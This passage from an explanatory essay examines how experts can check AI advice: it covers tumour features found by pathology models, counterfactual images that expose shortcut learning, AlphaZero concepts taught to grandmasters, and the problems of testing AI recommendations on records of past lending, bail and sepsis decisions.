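Next, the researchers used a separate image-similarity model to sort the patches into 200 groups by appearance. Together, the amounts of each group in a patient's slides explained 73% to 80% of the variance in risk scores, and ten of the groups explained about 60%. Patches in the highest-scoring group had an average risk score of 2.76, while the next highest group averaged 0.97. Patches showing cancer in blood or lymph vessels, a recognised danger sign, averaged 1.03. Pathologists who reviewed samples from the top group saw small clusters of abnormal tumour cells among fat, and the team named this the *tumour-adipose feature*.

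Human review of the groups mattered, because another of the ten consisted of out-of-focus image patches. In the first test set, patients with more of these patches had significantly lower risk scores. Blur itself doesn't lower a patient's risk, but most of these patches also showed a less aggressive type of tumour, which may explain the association.

The tumour-adipose feature predicted survival even among patients in a single depth category. This comparison matters because a tumour that grows through the bowel wall reaches fat, so the feature might only have indicated depth, which staging already covers.

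Five people then tried to identify the feature in 200 patches. Two pathologists agreed with the computer's grouping 87.0% and 90.5% of the time, and three people from outside pathology agreed with it 90.0% to 95.5% of the time. The feature is therefore visible and easy to learn. However, the survival analysis used software to measure the feature, so nobody had yet shown that a pathologist's own assessment would predict survival.

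### Teaching the feature to pathologists

In *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (2023), L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues tested this on 258 patients from a hospital in Monza, Italy. Two pathologists studied example patches and practised on archived cases. Each then examined every tumour slide through an ordinary microscope, without knowing how the patients had fared, and graded the feature as absent, in one place, in several places or widespread. Under the study plan, the last two grades counted as "present".

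After adjustment for cancer stage, patients with the feature died from any cause at about 1.55 times the rate of the others (95% confidence interval 1.07 to 2.25). For deaths from the cancer itself, the ratio was 1.86, but there were only 36 such deaths and the result could be due to chance (0.95 to 3.62).

Only patients in whom the feature was widespread had a higher risk of death. Their death rate was 1.87 times that of patients without the feature, while patients with the feature in one or several places did no worse than those without it. Within four years, 34 of the 63 patients with widespread involvement had died (54%), compared with 60 of the other 195 (31%). In 90% of cases, the pathologists agreed on whether the feature was widespread, but they agreed on the exact grade in only 72%.

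The outcomes could not have influenced the pathologists' grades, because the pathologists did not know them. Because the study used a new hospital, the feature is unlikely to have been a quirk of the slides or scanner in Graz. But the two pathologists had trained together, so others might apply the grades differently. Google, whose researchers had helped find the feature, paid for part of the study and helped design it.

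### A similar feature that pathologists found themselves

In 2021, the year the model's feature was published, pathologists in Augsburg, Germany, described a similar feature from their own observations. They called it SARIFA, short for *stroma areactive invasion front areas*. A tumour is SARIFA-positive if at least one gland or five tumour cells at its advancing edge touch fat directly, with no inflammation or scar-like tissue in between.

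In *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*, Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024) checked how far the tumour-adipose feature overlaps with SARIFA. Of 175 published patches with the feature, 66.9% met the definition of SARIFA, including all 25 of the most typical ones. None of 125 patches without the feature did. In most of the mismatches, a strip of other tissue separated the tumour from the fat. A few showed inflammatory cells or nerve tissue that resembled cancer.

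The mismatches suggest that the human definition may be better. Of 138 SARIFA-negative tumours, 45 had the tumour-adipose feature, and those patients did not have significantly worse survival. Direct contact with fat may therefore be what is linked to worse survival. The groups were small, though, and overall survival tended to be worse in patients with the feature.

Two teams using such different methods are unlikely to have made the same mistake, so their agreement is good evidence that the feature is real. The comparison is weaker evidence, because people who developed each feature helped write it and the reviewers worked from images already published as examples.

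There is now much more evidence on SARIFA. *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)* (Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues, 2026) combined results from eight groups of patients. SARIFA-positive patients died of their cancer at 1.77 times the rate of other patients (95% confidence interval 1.55 to 2.01; 5,932 patients), and from any cause at 1.53 times the rate (1.39 to 1.68; 4,545 patients). The original studies had adjusted for other risk factors. Chance is very unlikely to explain these differences, but the meta-analysis supports the model's feature only indirectly because every study used the human definition. Some of its authors had helped to develop SARIFA.

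None of this shows that using either feature helps patients. All of the studies looked back at old cases, in which doctors had chosen treatments for other reasons, and a sign that a patient will do badly does not show which treatment would help. The hints about treatment also conflict. In a Dutch study, chemotherapy seemed to help SARIFA-positive patients more than others, though the difference was not statistically significant. But predictions from gene activity suggest that SARIFA-positive tumours resist oxaliplatin, a common chemotherapy drug. A trial could settle the matter by randomly assigning patients to have their treatment chosen with or without the feature.

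The feature also does not account for everything that such models detect. Reitsam, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning-based H&E-derived risk scores in colorectal cancer*, examined a separately trained model in more than 4,000 patients. This model also gave higher risk scores to SARIFA-positive tumours. But in the 349 cases with enough data, SARIFA, tumour depth and lymph node status together explained only 29.6% of the variance in its scores. A pathologist who knows all three still could not check most of what determines a score.

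### Generated images, and a shortcut

Sorting patches works for features that occupy a small area. For subtler differences, researchers can generate altered versions of an image and see what changes a model's answer. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, did this for eight tasks with photographs of the eye, photographs of the retina and chest X-rays:

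1. They trained a classifier for the task and continued only if it was accurate, since otherwise there would be little to explain.
2. They trained an image generator to reproduce the pictures closely enough that the classifier gave the same answers.
3. They adjusted the generator's settings one at a time, and kept those that most changed the classifier's answer.
4. They showed a panel of clinicians, engineers and social scientists the same picture with each feature strengthened and weakened.

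These pictures show both where a classifier responds and what it responds to, while heat maps show only where. Several of the features matched existing medical knowledge. The cataract classifier responded to pale spokes in the lens, and the one for high blood pressure responded to narrowed arteries in the retina. Other features were new, such as paler eyelid edges, which raised the predicted chance of poorly controlled blood sugar, perhaps because diabetes often accompanies disease of the oil glands there.

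One classifier estimated from a photograph of the eye whether a patient had low haemoglobin, a sign of anaemia. It responded to paler blood vessels, as doctors would expect, but also to thicker eyeliner. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, who are also more likely to wear eyeliner. The classifier's use of eyeliner is an example of *shortcut learning*, in which a model relies on a cue that accompanies the right answer in its training data but has nothing to do with the disease.

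Two checks exposed the classifier's reliance on eyeliner. The generated pictures showed the eyeliner, and a further test found that the same change also raised the predicted chance that the patient was female. Testing the classifier on more photographs from the same clinics would not have revealed the problem, because eyeliner would have been correlated with low haemoglobin there too. The classifier might still have missed anaemia in men and in women without makeup.

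A chest X-ray classifier had a similar weakness. It was more likely to call an image abnormal if the exposure was different, whatever the state of the lungs. The panel suspected that the cause was portable X-ray machines, which give less consistent exposure and are often used for sicker inpatients. If so, the classifier was partly detecting how sick the staff already thought the patient was. Lang and colleagues suggest training separate models for portable and standard X-rays. Testing the existing model on each type separately would also show how much it depends on the machine, as the comparison within one depth category did for the tumour feature.

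Sometimes the problem is how patients came to be included in the data. A pale ring around the cornea and high blood sugar both become more common with age, yet a thicker ring lowered the predicted chance of high blood sugar. The photographs came from a screening programme that referred its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older people who remained were probably unusually healthy.

The pale eyelids are only a hypothesised sign of disease. The panel found them more plausible than eyeliner, but nobody taught doctors to grade them or tested them on new patients. Judging features by plausibility helps filter out shortcuts, but it is biased against features that medicine does not yet know. The form of the review can add to this bias. In *Counterfactual Diffusion Models*, a 2026 study of generated pathology images, three pathologists marked the features they saw on a predefined checklist. Such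 a checklist can confirm that a classifier responds to recognised features, but it gives reviewers no way to record a new one.

### Chess grandmasters and AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted ideas from AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

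The team compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred in a position with the lines it rejected. They then looked for a simple pattern in the network's internal activity that was consistently stronger along the preferred line. Each such pattern was a candidate concept, and candidates had to pass two filters:

- *Can it be taught?* The researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept, then tested it on new ones. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
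- *Is it new?* They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's own games described it better than patterns from human games did. This removed another 27.1% of those left.

In one position, a grandmaster wanted to move a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a small pawn move by the opponent, then retreated it to that square. The pawn move weakened the opposing king so much that White could later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, normally a bad trade, and come out ahead. The same sacrifice would lose without the pawn move.

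Each grandmaster solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions without any verbal explanation, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47% correct. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

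The grandmasters may have learned a more general lesson, that the answer to these puzzles tends to be a strange-looking move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it is less likely with such experienced players. A control group of grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero positions would have helped to distinguish this lesson from learning the concepts themselves. The researchers made that comparison only for the AI students, which learned more from the concept positions.

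A puzzle answer also counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. This is reasonable in chess, where the program's results prove its strength. In medicine, a similar test would show only that doctors had learned to predict the model's output, which they could do equally well if the model relied on an irrelevant cue such as eyeliner.

### From a model's signal to one that people can test

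These cases suggest a procedure for turning a model's signal into something professionals can check:

1. **Isolate the feature.** Measure how much of the model's output it accounts for, because a real feature that explains little of the score cannot justify the advice.
2. **Describe it.** The description should be exact enough to settle borderline cases, as "touching fat" does and "close to fat" does not. List what else the feature could stand for, such as age, sex or equipment, and see whether it still predicts the outcome when those are held constant.
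3. **Teach it.** Use near misses as well as clear examples, and compare the learners with people who studied something else.
4. **Score it blind.** Fix the threshold for "present" before anyone sees the outcomes.
5. **Test it on new data.** Choose a different institution, where the original shortcuts are less likely to hold, and an outcome that does not depend on the model or on expert opinion.
6. **Look for independent confirmation.** Ideally this comes from people who had no part in the discovery and used another method.

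Only the tumour-adipose feature has been through close to all six steps. The work took years, so the procedure suits kinds of advice that recur often, not a single puzzling case. Even after this work, finding the feature in a patient supports the model's advice but does not prove it. If the feature is absent, the advice may still be right, because the model may be responding to something else.

The procedure can also fail at the description stage. Lang and colleagues found some changes that experts could see in the generated pictures but could not put into words. Features may be harder to describe when the model is strong. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examines a chess network that plays at grandmaster level. The researchers could detect human ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the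 network's early layers, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy in the deeper layers, which drive its best play.

Teaching experts also achieves little when a signal is spread over many weak inputs. Suppose there are 101 independent visual signs, each present in 55% of sick people and 45% of healthy people. A model that diagnoses disease when more than half of the signs are present would be right about 84% of the time. A doctor who had learned five of them and used the same rule would be right only 59% of the time, so those five signs would be a poor check on the model even though each is real.

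Retinal photographs may be such a case. Neural networks can tell a person's sex from them almost perfectly, which eye doctors are not trained to do. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes an attempt to predict sex from features that people can measure, such as the angles of blood vessels, the shape of the optic disc and colour. Given a random man and woman, the combined measurements ranked the pair correctly about 78% of the time, compared with 93% to 97% for the networks. The comparison is rough because the groups differed. Even with heat maps, it is still unclear which features the networks use, according to *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (2026). The networks' answers are still easy to check because each person's sex is on record.

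## Testing advice on records of past decisions

A network's guess of a person's sex from a retinal photograph can be checked against existing records, but most professional advice has no recorded answer to check it against. Hospitals and lenders do keep large numbers of old cases, and running a new AI system on them is cheap and harms nobody. But these records show only the results of decisions people made, so if the AI would have decided differently, its choice has no recorded result. This problem is greatest for unfamiliar recommendations, because professionals seldom acted on them. In legal document review, the old files contain only earlier reviewers' labels, so a test on them measures agreement with those reviewers.

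### Refused borrowers and untested patients

A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan, and a hospital learns a test result only if a doctor orders the test. Researchers call these outcomes *selective labels*, because an earlier decision determined which cases have a recorded outcome. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of a judge who keeps a defendant in jail before trial, which prevents the events that a risk score is meant to predict, such as a missed court date or a new crime.

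*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) states the problem formally. A lender wants to know P(*Y* = 1 | *X*), the chance of default (*Y* = 1) for an applicant with recorded details *X*. Its records contain only approved applicants (*D* = 1), so a model trained on them estimates P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *D* = 1). These probabilities can differ whenever whoever approved the loans knew something relevant that is not in *X*.

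Suppose 1,000 loan applicants have almost no credit history. Loan officers interview them all, approve the 200 who can show steady work, and refuse the other 800. Nobody records what the officers learned in the interviews. Ten of the 200 borrowers default, which is 5%. An AI trained on these records learns that people with little credit history default 5% of the time, and it recommends lending to all 1,000. The bank loses money if more than 10% default. Here are two possible truths about the people it refused:

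| | Defaults among the 200 approved | Defaults among the 800 refused, had they borrowed | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's advice is wrong | 10 (5%) | 200 (25%) | 21% |
| The AI's advice is right | 10 (5%) | 32 (4%) | 4.2% |

The bank's records are identical in both cases. Testing the AI on approved loans that it did not see in training would not show which case is true, because its 5% forecast would be accurate for those loans in both. Without further assumptions, the default rate for all 1,000 applicants could be anywhere from 1%, if none of the refused applicants would have defaulted, to 81%, if all of them would have.

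*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) reaches a similar result for comparisons between algorithms and people. When the human decision-maker saw information that the algorithm did not, the data may support only a range of possible answers. Getting a single figure requires assuming that selection was unrelated to the outcome among people with the same recorded details, and that people of every kind had some chance of being selected. The first assumption fails in the lending example because of the interviews, and the second fails whenever advice is so unfamiliar that nobody has ever acted on it.

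Lenders have long tried to fill the gap with *reject inference*, which means estimating how refused applicants would have repaid. The simplest method gives each refused applicant the default rate of approved applicants with similar files. In the example this produces 5% for everyone, which repeats the AI's mistake. A more cautious lender might assume that refused applicants default at some multiple of that rate, but the result then depends on the multiple the lender chooses. Doubling the rate gives an estimate of 9% for all 1,000 applicants, and the AI's advice looks profitable. Tripling it gives 13%, and the advice looks likely to lead to large losses.

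Credit bureau files offer some evidence, since a person refused by one bank may borrow from another. But the second bank also selected its borrowers, perhaps after its own interview, and its loans may have differed in size or interest rate. A lender can create the missing records only by approving some applicants it would normally refuse, ideally picked at random. Otherwise, these records will still be missing after the lender adopts the AI. The model's refusals then determine which outcomes the lender sees next, as the set-up in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) shows.

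Another remedy, proposed in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, is to learn from human decisions where the experts are very confident and from recorded outcomes elsewhere. This is sensible if confident experts are nearly always right. But it also means that when experts are confident, an AI can never get credit for contradicting them, even though correct but unfamiliar advice would be most valuable there.

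### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Random assignment of cases sometimes provides the comparison that the records lack. If a court assigns cases to judges more or less at random, every judge sees a similar mix of defendants, but some judges release more than others. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used these differences in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* to compare an algorithm with judges who set bail.

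Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of them commit a crime before trial. A strict judge releases 80 of 100 similar defendants, and 15 of them commit a crime before trial. An algorithm ranks the lenient judge's 90 released defendants by risk and selects the ten riskiest for jail. If seven of those ten went on to commit a crime, 11 offenders remain among the other 80. The strict judge and the algorithm each leave 80 people free, but the algorithm's choice would have led to four fewer offenders. All the outcomes come from people who were actually released, so the comparison doesn't require guessing what a jailed defendant would have done.

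In one simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. These figures rest on more assumptions than the comparison above because the algorithm would also release people whom judges had jailed, and how they would have behaved can only be estimated.

Comparing judges can test advice to jail somebody whom a lenient judge released, but not advice to release somebody whom every judge would have jailed. Similarly, a bank with lenient and strict loan officers could test an AI's unfamiliar refusals but not its most unfamiliar approvals. The lenient judge has also already jailed the ten defendants who seemed most dangerous in court, perhaps because of something no file contained. The example therefore tests the algorithm only in combination with a lenient judge, and the algorithm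 might do worse alone. Judges may also care about outcomes that the algorithm does not predict, such as violent crime in particular.

Missing outcomes also make overrides hard to evaluate. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, develops methods for doing so in bail cases. It found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. This suggests that private information, though real, often does not help the people who have it. But the results varied between judges, so a court that abolished overrides might also lose some good ones.

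### Testing for heart attacks

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, took a different approach to missing results. They studied 246,265 emergency visits to a leading US hospital between 2010 and 2015. In 2.9% of the visits, doctors tested the patient for a new blockage in the heart's arteries, using either a stress test or catheterisation, in which a cardiologist passes an instrument into the arteries. Of the tested patients, 14.6% were then treated for a blockage. The researchers trained a model to predict which tested patients would be treated, using up to 16,405 details available at the start of the visit.

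Advice not to test a patient is fairly easy to check if doctors tested the patient anyway, because the result is on record. Among tested patients, only 1% of the tenth with the lowest predicted risk needed treatment, compared with 55% of the tenth with the highest. Mullainathan and Obermeyer calculate that 62% of the tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life saved, a common limit for judging whether care is worth its cost.

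Advice to test a patient whom the doctor did not test is harder to score. Taken at face value, the model's predictions implied that doctors had missed 2,738 positive results among high-risk patients in the data set aside for evaluation, about ten times the 266 they had found. Mullainathan and Obermeyer considered this implausible and found part of the reason. Doctors had often seen an ECG, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, that was not in the model's data. When the researchers added the tracings for patients who had them, the predicted risk fell for all the highest-risk untested patients. The missing information had therefore exaggerated many of the model's disagreements with doctors.

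The researchers then looked at events that occur whether or not a doctor orders a test. They counted patients who died, had a dangerous heart rhythm or returned with a diagnosed blockage within 30 days. Widely used clinical rules recommend considering a test when the risk of such an event is above 2%. The rate was 1.1% among all eligible untested patients but 8.3% among those in the two highest of ten risk groups. The model correctly identified these patients as being at high risk, even if it overstated how many had a blockage.

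Doctors seem not to have suspected a heart problem in many of the high-risk patients who had neither the main tests nor an ECG. Of these patients, 4.3% had an adverse event within 30 days. If doctors had recognised the danger but decided that a patient was too frail for invasive treatment, they would still have ordered an ECG, which is cheap, painless and useful for choosing drugs.

A natural experiment gave more direct evidence that testing would have helped. Patients do not choose which staff are on duty when they arrive, and some shifts test more people than others. Across all patients, more testing had no significant effect on health. But among the fifth of patients at highest risk, the one-year death rate was about 2.5 percentage points lower, a drop of about a third, for those who arrived on the highest-testing shifts than for those who arrived on the lowest-testing ones.

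This effect looks too large for the difference in testing to explain. In Mullainathan and Obermeyer's example for Monday evenings, the 10% of shifts that tested most would test 19.9% of the highest-risk patients, and the 10% that tested least would test 16.8%. Three more tests per 100 patients could hardly prevent two or three deaths. The researchers note that this measure misses some of the variation between shifts, so the real difference in testing may be larger. Staff who test more might also give better care in other ways, but then lower-risk patients should have benefited too, and they did not. The experiment also provides no evidence about patients whom even the highest-testing shifts would not test.

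The study suggests why some of the model's advice was unfamiliar. In a simplified version of the model, 49 variables were enough to predict doctors' testing decisions as well as possible, but predicting the test results took 224. Doctors gave roughly the right weight to most of the signs they used but neglected many others that were individually weak. They also tested too many patients with chest pain, the textbook symptom.

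Following up the untested patients worked because a blocked artery causes harm whether or not anyone tests for it. Lenders can't follow up rejected applicants in the same way, because applicants can't default on loans they never received.

### Estimating the results of a different treatment plan

Treatment advice raises a further difficulty because an intensive care patient needs a series of decisions, and each one affects the next. A *policy* is a rule that recommends an action for each condition a patient may be in. Researchers often produce policies with *reinforcement learning*, which searches for the sequence of actions with the best long-term result. *Off-policy evaluation* uses records of decisions made under one policy to estimate how another would have turned out.

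Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, explain the standard approach, called *importance sampling*. It looks for patients who happened to receive what the AI would have recommended, and gives them extra weight so that they also represent similar patients who did not. The estimate is

value of the AI's policy = (1/*N*) × the sum of *w* × *R* over all *N* patients

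where *R* is a patient's outcome, such as 1 for survival and 0 for death. The weight *w* is the product, over every decision in the patient's stay, of

(probability that the AI would choose the action taken) / (probability that clinicians would choose it)

If the AI always recommends a single action, the numerator of this fraction is 1 when the clinician took that action and 0 otherwise. A patient whose clinician departed from the AI's plan even once therefore gets a weight of zero.

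Suppose there are 10,000 patient records, each with five decisions, and clinicians chose the AI's preferred action 20% of the time at each step, independently of the other steps. About three patients (0.2⁵, or 0.032%) would have received the whole plan, and each has a weight of 3,125. If two of the three survived, the estimated survival rate is 2 × 3,125 / 10,000, or 62.5%. If chance had produced four such patients and all had survived, the estimate would be 125%, which is impossible. Analysts can avoid impossible results by dividing by the total of the weights instead of by the number of records, a method called weighted importance sampling, but the estimate would still depend on three or four patients.

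| How often clinicians chose the AI's action at each step | Records out of 10,000 that follow the plan for 5 steps | For 13 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3,277 | 550 |
| 50% | 313 | 1 |
| 20% | 3 | 0 |

The more unfamiliar the advice, the fewer records there are to test it on. There may be enough to test a plan that differs from normal practice in one step out of five, but usually not one that differs at every step.

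Analysts measure this loss with the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted patients who would provide about as much information. A common formula divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of the squared weights. It gives 100 for 100 patients with equal weights, but only about 1.2 if one patient has a weight of 901 and the other 99 each have a weight of 1.

Gottesman and colleagues tested a treatment policy on the records of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every four hours, the policy recommended one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and drugs that raise blood pressure. Of the 3,855 patients in the test data, on average only 25 had received exactly what it recommended throughout. These patients were also unusual, having stayed in intensive care for an average of 3.7 four-hour periods, compared with 13 for patients in general.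 Even a policy that always chose the clinicians' most common action matched the full treatment of only 167 patients.

When so few past decisions match a policy's advice, a terrible policy can look good. In one comparison, never giving any treatment appeared to beat both the learned policy and the clinicians, because the only untreated patients were those who had not needed treatment, and most of them survived.

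The calculation also requires the probability that clinicians would choose each action. *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* points out that nobody knows this probability for human decisions, so analysts must estimate it. The main alternative is to build a model of how patients respond to treatment and run the AI's policy on it. This uses every record, but the model has to extrapolate for unfamiliar actions. In Gottesman and colleagues' test, this method gave the learned policy a score that implied no patient would die, although 21% of the real patients had died.

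### The AI Clinician

The best-known use of these methods is in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018). The paper reported that the AI's treatments had a reliably higher estimated value, on average, than those of human clinicians. In a separate group of patients, mortality was lowest when the doses clinicians gave matched the AI's recommendations.

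The second result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Gottesman and colleagues showed that such a pattern can arise easily. For their own sepsis policy, they plotted mortality against the gap between the recommended and actual doses. The curve was U-shaped, with the fewest deaths where the gap was zero. They got the same shape for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so large doses go with both large gaps and high mortality. Komorowski and two others from the AI Clinician team co-wrote this analysis, which examined a related policy and not the AI Clinician itself.

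After Jeter and colleagues challenged the AI Clinician study, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in detail in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* and maintained that the system could make useful recommendations. Old records could not settle the dispute, because both sides were using data on patients whom clinicians had treated by their own judgment.

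In one check, which required no outcomes, Gottesman and colleagues repeated their training process on the same data. The process began by sorting patients' conditions into 100 groups from a random starting point. When they changed the starting point, the resulting policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. A surprising recommendation that disappears after retraining is probably an accident of the method, but one that persists could still be wrong because every run learns from the same flawed records. The policies in this study, for example, tended to recommend very little treatment for the sickest patients, because such patients often died despite aggressive treatment and there were almost no records of what happened without it.

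They advise researchers to evaluate only policies close to what doctors already do, because "we cannot evaluate things that we have not tried". In their view, records can help doctors copy "the best doctors at their best moments", but cannot reveal an excellent treatment plan that nobody has used. This rule is statistically sound, but it also means that testing on records favours familiar advice, much as scoring by agreement with experts does.

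### When to start vasopressin

A more recent study reduced this problem by asking a narrower question. Doctors usually treat the dangerously low blood pressure of septic shock with norepinephrine first and may later add a second drug, vasopressin. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning on the records of 3,608 patients from five California hospitals to find a rule for when to add vasopressin. The AI only had to decide each hour whether to start it.

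In a test on the records of 10,217 patients from 227 other US hospitals, the rule would have given vasopressin to 87% of them, while doctors gave it to 31%. It would also have started vasopressin earlier, at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.37 in practice. Guidelines suggest adding vasopressin when the norepinephrine dose is about 0.25 to 0.50, according to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*.

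The rule did better than the doctors' decisions when evaluated by weighted importance sampling. In a separate analysis that adjusted for recorded differences between patients, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when treatment matched the rule (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). The team also looked for links that should not exist, such as one between following the rule and dying in an odd-numbered hour, and found none. Simpler rules, such as starting vasopressin above a fixed norepinephrine dose, did worse than the doctors.

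Few patients had received exactly the treatment the AI recommended, however. Doctors started vasopressin in 2,362 patients for whom the rule also recommended it, but they started it in the recommended hour for only 14% of them. The mortality analysis counted agreement hour by hour, so it included matching hours from many patients who had not received the whole plan. The result also depended on the analysts' choices. The benefit was no longer statistically significant when they divided time into two-hour blocks instead of one-hour blocks, or when they gave every component of the AI's goal equal weight.

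Unrecorded differences between patients could also have affected the result. The team calculated an *E-value*, which is how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be associated with both the treatment and the outcome to explain the result away. It was 1.46, so a factor that changed both by about 46% could be enough. The data did not include the source of the infection or how soon doctors had dealt with it, and these could plausibly matter that much.

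Earlier trials also suggest a smaller benefit. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide to AI studies for clinicians, cites pooled trials in which drugs of this type reduced the risk of death by about 5%, with a range that included no effect (relative risk 0.95, 0.87 to 1.04). It concludes that the new result calls for caution. These trials mostly tested whether to give such drugs, while the AI's rule concerns when to give them, so they do not refute it. Natalie Achamallah, a critical care physician quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, said the study does not show reinforcement learning to be better than clinicians at these decisions. A randomised trial described in *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* compares starting vasopressin at a norepinephrine-equivalent dose of 0.1 with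 starting it at 0.4, which tests earlier treatment but not the AI's rule.

### A false improvement in stroke treatment

A high E-value can be misleading too. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) trained policies to choose anti-clotting drugs, using records of 44,894 stroke patients in South Korea. Importance sampling was unusable because its effective sample size was only 0.21%, or about 94 patients. Rhee instead used *fitted Q-evaluation*, which trains a separate model to predict how patients would fare if doctors followed the AI's policy from each point onward.

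The AI's apparent advantage over the physicians shrank when Rhee adjusted for how ill patients were before treatment. In the version with the strongest result, the improvement was initially small (0.0101 on the study's scale) but very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0002), with an approximate E-value above 18. However, the AI's goal was based mainly on patients' disability after three months, which depends heavily on the initial severity of the stroke. Rhee therefore predicted each patient's result from their condition before treatment and scored the policy only on the difference between the predicted and actual results. The improvement fell to 0.0025, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.291). The E-value did not reveal the problem because it concerns factors missing from the data, whereas stroke severity was in the data and had distorted the score itself.

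Subtracting the prediction may also have removed some real benefit, up to 27% by Rhee's estimate, but that is too little to explain the drop. The finding shows that a policy can pass the usual statistical checks without any convincing evidence that it would help patients. It comes from one registry, though, and does not prove that earlier studies were wrong.

Newer AI systems also face a shortage of matching records. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) tests sepsis policies on 500 patients. For one comparison policy trained by reinforcement learning, the effective sample size was 1.0, so almost all the weight fell on a single patient. The study relies mainly on fitted Q-evaluation instead, and states that its estimates are not measured effects on mortality.

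### Predicting outcomes that arrive late

Sometimes the AI's advice has been followed, but the long-term outcome is not yet known. Researchers may then use a *surrogate outcome*, an early measurement that stands in for the later one, such as blood pressure in place of heart attacks. One measurement rarely captures everything that matters, so they may combine several into a *surrogate index*. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) defines this as a prediction of the long-run outcome from short-term measurements and other information about each person.

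Athey and colleagues' method needs two sets of data. Older records contain both the early measurements and the late outcome, and the researchers use them to learn how the measurements predict the outcome. A new experiment contains only the early measurements. The researchers predict the late outcome for each person in the experiment, then compare the average predictions for its two groups.

Suppose older records show that 10% of patients whose blood pressure is under control after six months have a heart attack within ten years, compared with 20% of the rest. In a new experiment, an AI chooses the drugs for half of the patients. After six months, 70% of them have their blood pressure under control, compared with 50% of those whose doctors chose. The predicted ten-year risks are:

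- with the AI, 0.70 × 10% + 0.30 × 20% = 13%
- without it, 0.50 × 10% + 0.50 × 20% = 15%

The AI's advice therefore seems to prevent two heart attacks per 100 patients, and the researchers know this nine and a half years early.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three conditions for such an estimate to be valid. First, the two groups must be comparable at the start, which random assignment ensures. Second, once the early measurements and the patient's initial characteristics are known, also knowing the treatment must not help predict the late outcome (the *surrogacy* condition). Third, the link between early measurements and late outcomes must be the same in the experiment as in the older records.

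Surrogacy fails if the treatment affects the late outcome by a route that the early measurements miss. The AI might favour a drug that controls blood pressure well but slowly damages the heart. If that damage adds three percentage points to the risk of a heart attack, the true risk with the AI is 16%, and the advice harms patients even though the index shows a benefit. Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*. Adding more early measurements helps only if one of them detects the damage.

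Surrogacy can fail even when a treatment affects the late outcome only through the early measurement. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that the index can exaggerate the benefit if an unrecorded factor affects both the early measurement and the late outcome. For instance, patients who take their pills reliably may also exercise more, so in the older records some of the benefit of exercise looks like a benefit of blood pressure control.

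The third condition is especially hard to meet when the advice is unfamiliar, because the older records come from patients treated in the usual way. Mortality slippage in life insurance has the same weakness, because insurers use past experience to convert full underwriting results into expected deaths.

The surest way to check an index is to wait for the long-term outcomes and compare its estimates with them. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) did this for a business that wanted to increase its revenue from customers over 18 months. From the second month on, estimates based on the index were indistinguishable from those based on actual 18-month revenue. Choosing whom to target by early revenue alone did not detectably improve on the company's existing approach. This was a favourable case because early and late revenue are the same kind of outcome, and 18 months is much shorter than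 the decades life insurers have to wait.

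## Random audits in insurance and credit underwriting

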